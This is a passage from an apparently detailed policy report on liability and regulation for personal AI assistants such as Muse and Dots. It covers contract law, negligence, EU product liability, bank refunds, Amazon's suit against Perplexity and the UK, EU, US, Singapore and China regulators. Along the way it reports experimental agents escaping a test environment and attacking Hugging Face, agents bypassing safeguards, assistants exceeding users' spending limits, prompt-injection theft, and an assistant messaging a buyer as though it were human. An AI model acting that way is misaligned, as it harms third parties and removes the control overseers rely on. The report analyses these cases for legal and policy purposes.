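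American companies have more freedom. If the terms limit damages to a year's fees, a customer who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, about a fifth of the cost of the hotel. Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration and bar customers from joining class actions. Judges can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but few people will pay a lawyer to challenge them over one hotel room. Many companies' terms make the user responsible for safe use, as Burgess would, but consumer law doesn't always let companies enforce them.

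Terms bind only the people who accept them. Suppose an assistant has a record that a user's friend is allergic to nuts, but still orders a dinner with nuts in it. If the friend has never used the assistant, its terms can't reduce the friend's claim. A start-up that pays compensation may claim from the company that rents it the model, but that contract probably caps liability too, and courts are less willing to release a business than a consumer from terms it agreed to.

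### Negligence and what a company should foresee

The friend with the allergy has no contract to rely on, so they would probably sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. They could sue the assistant's maker for failing to check orders against stored allergies, or the host for not looking at the menu.

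Financial loss is harder to recover. English courts rarely award damages for it in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's affairs, and many American courts also restrict such claims. A user could argue that a company offering to manage people's bookings has taken on that responsibility. The Toronto buyer would find that harder to argue, because Meta never offered to manage the buyer's plans for the evening.

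Foreseeability is likely to be the most contested requirement. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions they took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. If courts accepted that argument too readily, liability would be lowest for the assistants that people understand least.

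California has barred one version of this defence since 1 January 2026. Under a law known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers users as well as developers, neither Meta nor a user in Robb's position can blame Muse in this way. But defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

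On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive actions to complete a task, removed safeguards during testing, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

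On this theory, it was enough to know that agents like these might break into other people's computers, without predicting which site they would attack or how. This fits ordinary negligence law, where the defendant usually has to foresee the general kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events. Applied to assistants, the theory would make a second incident of the same kind much more expensive than the first. After the keyboard sale, for example, Meta would have difficulty arguing that another unwanted visit was unforeseeable.

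Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good point about fairness, but it is awkward for OpenAI on foreseeability, since OpenAI could foresee a risk that every lab has identified.

However, Bonta's suit relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not on negligence, so a win would not directly establish the theory for people who sue over a dot. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties, which go to public funds. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

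### Product liability in the European Union

A person who sues over a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes clear that software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered. Anyone the product injures can claim, including the friend with the allergy, and no contract term can exclude this liability.

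A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider any ability it has to learn or gain new features after release. Makers can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if it came from an update or another part of the product under their control. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. If a prompt injection exploits a defect in an assistant, the assistant's maker has to pay in full and try to recover the money from the attacker.

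Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective until the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would matter a great deal in a dispute over an assistant, because its maker holds nearly all of the records. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of its incidents, and a European claimant could use a similar refusal of a court order to have the product presumed defective.

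None of this helps someone with a £900 hotel bill. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose assistant deleted its photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. But a wasted booking is purely financial loss, and a breach of privacy doesn't qualify by itself either, so most of the known incidents with Muse would fall outside the directive. (The UK, which is no longer bound by EU law, still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which wouldn't cover the booking either.)

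Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Claimants are in a poor position if their state misses the deadline, because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, one week before the cut-off, but it may not stay under the old rules for long. A substantial modification, including one made through an update, counts as putting a new product on the market, and OpenAI regularly changes the models behind Dots. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial, and whether each new subscriber to an online service receives a new product.

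A second proposal would have helped the hotel guest more. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people suing over someone's fault to get evidence and prove causation, including for kinds of loss that the product rules don't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Those claims therefore still depend on each country's law of fault.

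### The American chatbot cases

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the first major cases involving language models have been about deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

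The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Like the far less serious hotel booking, the case raises the question of how far a company can rely on rules that it knows many users won't read or follow.

More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three further negligence suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed ten counts in June, including negligence and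 strict liability, and named OpenAI's chief executive as a defendant. The number of suits shows that lawyers think the claims are worth bringing, but it is weak evidence of whether they will win.

The recent case that comes closest to involving a personal assistant is about medication. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. OpenAI can dispute what caused her death because she still had to follow the schedule herself. If an assistant had cancelled her repeat prescription, she would not have had to take that step.

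For the same reason, companies should find it harder to defend assistants as speech. Judge Conway had to separate the design of an app from the words it produced. A missing spending limit, or a connector that can delete anything, is plainly part of the design. American law would still restrict claims for purely financial loss, so this would mainly help people who are injured.

### When the bank has to refund

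Payment rules give the fastest remedy where they apply. A UK bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It can't treat the use of the right card details alone as proof that the customer consented. Customers lose this protection if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details.

The £900 payment was probably still authorised. Under these rules, customers give consent in the form they have agreed with the bank, and the user did arrange for the assistant to pay with this card. The bank never saw the instruction that set the £500 limit. If the user had paid by credit card, UK law would also have made the lender liable for any breach of contract by the hotel, but the hotel supplied exactly what the assistant ordered.

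Under American rules on debit cards and bank transfers, customers who give somebody access to an account bear the loss if that person exceeds their authority, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The official commentary gives the examples of a family member and a co-worker. A bank would surely argue that the same applies to software, although the rule refers to a "person". Someone whose assistant has made one bad payment should therefore tell the bank as well as change the assistant's settings.

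Theft through prompt injection is harder to classify. The payment looks unauthorised because the user never wanted to pay the thief, but the user's assistant made it with access the user had granted. A bank could also argue that giving card details to an assistant was gross negligence, though that argument gets weaker as more banks and payment firms build services for assistants to use.

The bank can also prevent the loss. For an online card payment as large as £900, a UK bank normally has to verify the customer, often through its own app, with the amount and the payee on the screen. The assistant doesn't write this prompt, so it can't misdescribe the booking there. The check also affects who pays, because a user who taps "approve" without reading has clearly authorised the payment, and the assistant's maker has a good argument that the user could have stopped it.

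### Assistants in shops that forbid them

The user may also have trouble with the shop, because some shops don't allow assistants. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up, over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

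Amazon won at first. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook beat Power Ventures, a firm that kept sending messages through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It found that the judges in Power Ventures had assumed there was access without discussing the question. It also worried that Amazon's reading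 of the law could turn ordinary customers into criminals for helping Perplexity to get in.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). This argument is close to Calabresi's principle. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case has gone back to the lower court. In an amended complaint from 21 September, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

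Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the ruling concerns agents on the shopper's own machine. Muse and Dots browse from cloud computers that their makers run, so a machine under Meta's control does contact Amazon. The judges said they weren't deciding what would happen if Perplexity controlled its assistant in a way that entered Amazon's servers. A court could therefore follow the opinion and still rule against Meta.

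The court also left Amazon free to set terms for its customers, and the pop-up that blocks Muse cites conditions to which "our customers have agreed". If the user counts as the one entering the shop, the user is also responsible for breaking its rules. A customer whose account Amazon closed over a visit by Muse would have to seek compensation from Meta, under Meta's terms. The judges also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in tort, the area of law that includes negligence, which is the question that matters most to anyone an assistant harms.

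### Strict liability and insurance

Under existing law, then, the user in Leeds has one decent claim, and it may cost more to pursue than it's worth. A claim is worth bringing only when

$$q \times L > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance of winning, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of bringing it. With even odds, the hotel claim is worth £450, and an expert to examine the assistant's records could easily charge more than that. If 2,000 users lose £900 each and nobody sues, the company keeps a fault that costs its customers £1.8 million.

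Strict liability would make the company pay without proof of carelessness. The usual objection is that companies would then withhold useful products or charge much more for them, but this fear seems exaggerated for mistaken purchases. If an assistant has a million subscribers and one in 500 loses £900 each year, paying them all would cost £1.80 per subscriber a year, or roughly 1% of a $20-a-month subscription. Handling the claims would add to that, but the company could avoid most of them by making its software enforce the spending limit.

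False claims are a more serious problem, because a guest who has changed their mind could blame the assistant. To reduce this risk, the company could be strictly liable only when an action breaks a limit in the record of the user's request. The user in Leeds would qualify, while someone who asked for "somewhere nice" and disliked the price would have to prove carelessness. Both sides would need the record, so the user should have a copy that the company can't alter.

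The objection is stronger where losses are large or happen together. If purchases go wrong independently, the number of losses in a year will rarely differ from the expected 2,000 by more than about 90, and an insurer can easily set a price. But one faulty update could affect 5% of subscribers in a day, causing 50,000 losses that total £45 million, or 25 times the normal annual cost. Insuring many small start-ups together wouldn't spread this risk if they all rent the same model, because they would all fail on the same day.

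Some insurers are already wary of covering harm from generative AI, and since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude it. A start-up that can't get insurance may have to stay out of the market, while Meta and OpenAI can pay from their own funds. Unlimited strict liability could therefore leave users with fewer companies to choose from. Capping each claim for financial loss, but not for injury, would make the risk easier to insure.

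Britain's law on self-driving cars is a useful model. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, someone injured by a car that is driving itself can claim from the car's insurer, which then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule for assistants, the friend with the allergy wouldn't have to find out whether the model, the memory or the restaurant connector had failed. But the scheme works because every car on the road needs insurance, and nobody checks for a policy when someone installs OpenClaw at home. Household insurance might cover a guest's allergic reaction, but almost certainly not a stranger's wasted drive.

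## What regulators require of companies that launch assistants

Few people will sue over a £900 hotel room, and those who do can only recover what they have already lost. A regulator can act for all customers at once by pressing a company to change its terms before a launch, demanding records that no customer could get, and fining it afterwards. But neither Meta nor OpenAI needed a general licence to offer an assistant to the public in the UK, the EU or the United States. Regulators there rely mostly on laws about consumers, personal data and financial services, many of which are older than language models.

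### The UK's joint warnings

British regulators have written about personal assistants in unusual detail. Four of them share the work and coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF* that the forum can't break a deadlock between its members.

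On 30 October 2026, the four DRCF regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), about their work so far and "how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents". On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published their letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, which set out what the regulators expect of companies that launch these products.

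*Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) also quotes the letter's advice that companies should talk to regulators "early and openly". The regulators wrote that some had done so, but complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The passage names no company, so it is unclear whether they meant Meta. Late contact weakens a regulator a great deal, because it is much easier to get a default setting changed before millions of people have accepted it.

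Muse launched in the UK on 24 November. The CMA and the ICO published statements about it that day, and the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in finance.

| Regulator | What it wants from an assistant's maker | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Honest marketing, fair terms, and settings people can understand and use | Harm that involves no unfair treatment of consumers |
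| ICO | Users and other people can understand and control what happens to their data | Harm that involves no personal data |
| FCA | Authorisation before the assistant carries out regulated financial activities | Most ordinary errands |
| Ofcom | Protection from illegal content and content harmful to children, if the service falls under the Online Safety Act | Most of what an assistant does in its user's accounts |

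### Fair terms and understandable settings

UK consumer law holds a business responsible for what the AI agents it uses do. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the CMA's guidance of 9 March applies the same rules to agents as to staff, and companies that break them can be fined up to 10% of their global turnover.

In its launch statement, the CMA (2026) applied those rules to assistants that people use themselves. A company must present its assistant as it really works and tell people about its risks and limits when they sign up. Later, it must give them relevant information when they need it, including the possible consequences of each level of access or autonomy. Users must be able to control the assistant easily. The terms must match the marketing and "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".

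The CMA's approach sets a tougher standard than the one Meta applied to the keyboard sale, when it relied on Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting. Under the CMA's approach, a company must have permission and also make the effect of that permission clear.

Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the British launch, and changed its terms after their talks "to make them fairer for consumers". Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA didn't say which clauses changed, so Meta may have dropped an unfair limit on compensation or only reworded a paragraph. If the CMA had published the old and new clauses, other companies could have copied the new ones without weeks of talks.

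The CMA also advised users to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and perhaps to start with few permissions. This is sensible for anyone who has the time, but most users will reasonably leave their settings alone, as the calculation about marketplace sellers showed. The CMA's demands on companies therefore matter much more than its advice to users.

The CMA could fine Meta up to about $20 billion for failing to meet those demands, a tenth of the company's 2025 sales of about $200 billion. Its fines so far have been much smaller. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that between April and mid-October 2026 the CMA settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. It had opened 20 investigations since its new powers began in 2025. The targets of the six newest included Microsoft, but not Meta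 or OpenAI. The CMA has yet to fine a company over an assistant, but companies can't infer from this record that it would be lenient.

### Personal data about users and everyone else

In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold wrote that Meta must ensure "users and the wider public can meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme with the ICO.

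The words "wider public" matter because most of an assistant's safeguards protect only the user. UK data protection law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so a user who lets Muse remember a friend's nut allergy breaks no data protection rule. Meta is not exempt, and an allergy is health information, which a company may use only on a few legal grounds. One is the explicit consent of the person concerned, which the user can't give on the friend's behalf.

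The friend also has the right to see the data, correct it and, in many cases, have it deleted. These rights are hard to use because the friend would first have to suspect that the entry existed, and Meta would then have to find one person in the memories of many users without revealing those users' private notes. The law requires companies that get a person's data from someone else to tell that person, unless this would take disproportionate effort. For an assistant that reads millions of mailboxes, that exception could easily apply in most cases.

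It can also be unclear which company owes these duties. Data protection law puts most of them on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. SCL's *When AI Acts* describes the ICO's difficulty in telling controllers from processors when different organisations supply the model, the software around it, the tools and the data sources. These roles are easy to assign for Muse, because Meta supplies most of these parts, but much harder for a start-up that rents its model and uses six outside connectors.

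Data protection law comes closer than consumer law to requiring a check in advance. Before a company starts using data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must assess that risk in writing. If it can't bring a high risk down, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. But the company does the assessment itself, so if it is too optimistic about its safeguards, it won't consult the ICO.

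The ICO has got results from large AI companies, but slowly. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that after two years of scrutiny, ten developers, including Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised changes such as clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO is still checking whether they deliver. By comparison, Muse reached 10 million downloads less than three months after its American launch.

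The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that bypassed protections in tests or in use. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". In lawsuits, California's AB 316 similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

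### When an assistant needs a financial licence

Finance is the one area where an assistant's maker may need permission before launching it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA's main concern is an agent that goes from giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions.

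Suppose a user asks an assistant what to do with £5,000. If it explains how savings accounts work, it is giving general information. If it recommends a particular investment, it may be giving financial advice. If it finds a loan to add to the £5,000, it may be acting as a credit broker, and if it transfers the money, it may be providing a payment service. Advice, credit broking and payment services can each require authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, but a user may ask for all of these things in one conversation without noticing a difference between them.

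A company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, adds that some products will need authorisation from the first day, while others will need it later, as they develop. The second group is harder to police, because even the engineers who write an update that lets an assistant compare loans may not realise they are launching a financial service.

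The legal requirement to get permission first seems to have affected what Meta released. Meta launched Muse in the UK without access to bank balances or statements, and said it would connect to UK banks only after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needed (Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). Meta may have had other reasons to wait, but this is the clearest case in the UK of a company holding back part of an assistant.

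Albu reports that the FCA also expects banks to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments at all. In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and that by 30 November it had described examples of good and poor practice.

The rules on payments may change. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the FCA said in March it would consider whether payments by agents need new regulation. The question of consent is still open, as the hotel example showed.

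Ofcom has a narrower role under the Online Safety Act, which covers search services and services where users encounter each other's content. In November 2024, Ofcom told companies that AI tools which search more than one website or database can count as search services. An assistant that browses the web for its user could well count as one. Its maker would then have to assess and reduce the risk of showing people illegal content, and protect any children likely to use the service. Those duties concern what users see, so they would do little about an assistant that sends the wrong email.

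### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The EU has the most detailed AI law of the places considered here, but it doesn't fit personal assistants well. The AI Act bases the duties of people and companies on their role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that offers an assistant to the public is therefore usually a provider under the Act, although the other sections call it the deployer.

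| Who | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Meta, for the Muse Spark model | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Meta, for Muse itself | Provider of an AI system |
| A start-up that builds an assistant on a rented model | Provider of an AI system |
| An accountant who uses a dot to write to clients | Deployer |
| A passenger who uses a dot to rebook a holiday flight | None |

The passenger has no role under the Act because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. This is reasonable, since few people could write a compliance plan for their private use of an assistant. But the Act relies on deployers for tasks such as supervising high-risk systems, watching for problems and keeping logs. When a private person uses the assistant, nobody has those duties unless the provider has taken them on.

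Since August 2025, model providers have had to document their models and give companies that build on them the information they need to understand what the models can and can't do. For the start-up with a rented model, this is roughly the disclosure duty Reed and colleagues want suppliers to have. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, which are harms on a very large scale, not single incidents such as an unwanted visit to one flat in Paris.

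Only high-risk systems face the strictest duties, such as risk management, logging, accuracy and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product such as a machine or medical device, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes choosing job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance and deciding who gets public benefits. The list doesn't cover an assistant for booking flights, but it probably covers one that its maker sells for shortlisting job candidates.

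The user can also affect which duties apply, because the Act classifies systems by purpose and a personal assistant's purpose depends on what its user asks it to do. A café owner who has an ordinary assistant rank job applicants may be using it for a high-risk purpose and can take on the provider's duties. A parent who asks the same assistant to compare babysitters is acting privately and probably takes on none. Most of what Muse and Dots do falls outside the Act's list of high-risk purposes.

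The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A simpler duty may do more to help people like the Toronto buyer. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It isn't obvious that a message from a neighbour's Marketplace account comes from software. If the rule covers people whom an assistant contacts for its user, as its wording suggests, the message "Yep, I'm here!" would need an AI label. A company could argue that its assistant interacts directly only with its own user, and the courts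 haven't settled the point.

Dots reached the EU on 2 December 2026, and Muse is due there on 7 December. Both are subject to EU data protection law, which the British version still closely resembles, and to EU rules on unfair terms and misleading sales practices. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, after a 2024 review found consumer law too weak on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The act could address assistants that make users feel guilty for ending a conversation or that rank options by commission, but new EU laws usually take years to agree and apply.

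### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The United States has no general federal law on AI or personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a 1914 statute that, since an amendment in 1938, has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company says its assistant always asks before making a purchase, but the assistant sometimes doesn't, the FTC has a straightforward case.

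A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to each of a large number of people can count as substantial. In a case like Robb's, the argument would be mostly about whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury. Meta could say that any seller can avoid the problem by choosing a different setting, and the FTC could reply that nobody can reasonably avoid a risk they don't know about.

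The FTC's remedies are weaker than the CMA's. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this law. Instead it obtains an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks them. A Supreme Court decision in 2021 also removed the FTC's quickest way to get consumers their money back.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has become more interested in AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. An investigation doesn't show that anyone broke the law, but the FTC can use one to obtain internal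 records of how often an assistant's safeguards fail, which none of the companies publishes in full.

State laws fill some of the gaps. California lets people see and delete the data that larger companies hold about them. Its SB 243 requires makers of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. An assistant that remembers its user and asks about their evening might or might not be covered.

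An older California law shows how hard it is to write a rule for third parties. Since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot to sell something online with the intent to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity. The law does not appear to cover the keyboard sale, because it requires intent to deceive and defines a bot as an account whose actions are almost all automatic. Robb meant no deception, and he ran his account himself on most days.

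Companies also can't be sure how long state rules will last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's powers before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people who supervise a reliable system tend to trust it too much.

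That advice suits personal assistants well, but the framework mainly addresses organisations, which can train their staff. Singapore's cyber and digital agencies issued an advisory for private users on 6 November. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports the agencies' warning that users remain responsible for how they use personal agents and may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances. The CMA put more emphasis on the supplier, which knows far more about the product than its customers do. Both positions can be correct as statements of law, but the CMA's is a better guide to preventing harm, for the reasons of cost given in the section on dividing responsibility.

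China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies register their models before release. The assessment focuses on what a model writes, including political content, so a registered assistant might still disclose its user's address. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Its data protection law requires separate consent for sensitive information such as health and finances.

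### Whether existing law is enough

The British regulators jointly hold that the law already applies to personal assistants. There are good reasons for this position. A rule against misleading people covers a confusing permission screen even if Parliament never considered such screens, and a company can't escape the rule by redesigning its product. A law written for Muse in the autumn of 2026 might not fit whatever replaces it. Most of the known incidents also fall under some existing rule. The Signal messages and the shared chats raise data protection questions, and "Allow Always" falls under consumer law.

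But the same regulators have described problems that existing law handles badly. The DRCF published a foresight paper in March 2026 on agents that act for their users, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes these agents as exposing gaps that regulation by sector wasn't built to address. In another publication, the DRCF observed that "agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, sees the line between regulated and unregulated advice blurring.

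The division of duties among regulators causes part of the trouble. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, which could involve all four British regulators at once. They might all ask the company for the same records, or each might wait for another to begin. Joint letters help with the duplicate requests. To avoid the delay, the regulators could agree on a lead regulator for each large assistant to take the first complaint and bring in the others. Companies have asked for coordination across regulators and for rules that depend on how much autonomy an agent has, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

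Another criticism is that nobody has to approve an assistant before its launch. Approval would delay good products as well as bad ones, so it is worth having only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a review takes $w$ weeks, and each user loses a benefit worth $b$ for every week of delay. Without a review, there is a chance $p$ that the assistant has a serious flaw, which costs the average user $h$ a week until the company fixes it after $t$ weeks. If a review would find the flaw with probability $r$, it is worthwhile when

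$$p \times r \times h \times t > b \times w.$$

As a guess, an assistant might be worth £2 a week to each user and have a 30% chance of a serious flaw that takes eight weeks to fix. An eight-week review might find half of all such flaws. With these numbers, the review is worthwhile only if the flaw costs the average user more than about £13 a week. The booking mistakes in the previous section, where one user in 500 loses £900 a year, cost the average user less than 4p a week. A flaw that let thieves take £2,000 from one user in 100 each week would cost the average user £20 a week.

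This supports requiring approval for particular powers, such as moving money, rather than for assistants as a whole. The FCA's licences already work this way, and Parliament could extend the approach to other actions that can do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as changing a prescription. For everything else, companies could be required only to notify the regulators some weeks before launch. That would deal with the complaint about late contact while placing little burden on companies, which would be free to launch once the notice period ended.

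Public services are another gap in the rules. Loosemore argues that the British government has published no position on agents that use these services for citizens, and that technology companies will set the norms if it doesn't. A mistaken benefit claim can do far more damage than a bad purchase, and a 14-day right to cancel won't fix it.

Third parties have the weakest protection. They never see the settings that the CMA wants companies to explain, and they can't use data rights over entries they don't know about. The FTC can count their losses as injury to consumers, but people who don't know that software was involved have no reason to complain. Labels on messages that an assistant sends without its user's review would at least let recipients know that software was involved. The EU may already require such labels, and the British regulators could ask for them before the next assistant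 launches.

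## Testing an assistant and widening access in stages

Once a company has met the legal duties described in the previous section, it decides for itself when its assistant is ready for the public. It can choose a staged release, offering the assistant first to few people or with few powers, then widening access as evidence comes in. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follow a similar order for models, from research in sealed-off test environments to internal use and then public use.

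### A release as six decisions

For a personal assistant, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Evidence it can give | Result that should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use it | Common faults, and how it behaves in real mailboxes over several weeks | A serious unauthorised action that the engineers can't explain |
| Outsiders test it | How it copes with attackers, and with people who don't share the company's assumptions | An attack that gets private data out or starts a payment |
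| A limited group uses it | Failure rates in ordinary life, and what users believed they had allowed | A failure rate above the company's limit, or many users who misread the same prompt |
| More people use it | Rare failures, and harm to people other than users | One severe failure that could happen again, or a rate that rises as the group widens |
| It gets more powers | How often it misuses each new power | Harm that users can't undo |
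| It enters more countries | How it handles other languages, shops and laws | Clearly worse results than at home, or a missing licence |

Before each step begins, the company should write down which results would stop the rollout. A team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to treat every failure as an exception.

Staff testing stops some bad ideas. Meta had human contractors handle calls for Muse in an internal experiment, but ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). But employees know more than most users about what the product can do, and some may be reluctant to criticise a colleague's work.

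Outside testers need good access to be useful. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased versions of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of Dots, along with models that lacked some guardrails. Without this access, the institute would have had to guess where the weak points were. But it was testing for misuse in biology, and such tests won't show whether an assistant makes everyday mistakes such as booking the wrong hotel.

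When testing with a limited group, the company has to ask users whether the assistant did what they wanted, because its logs alone aren't enough, as the keyboard sale showed.

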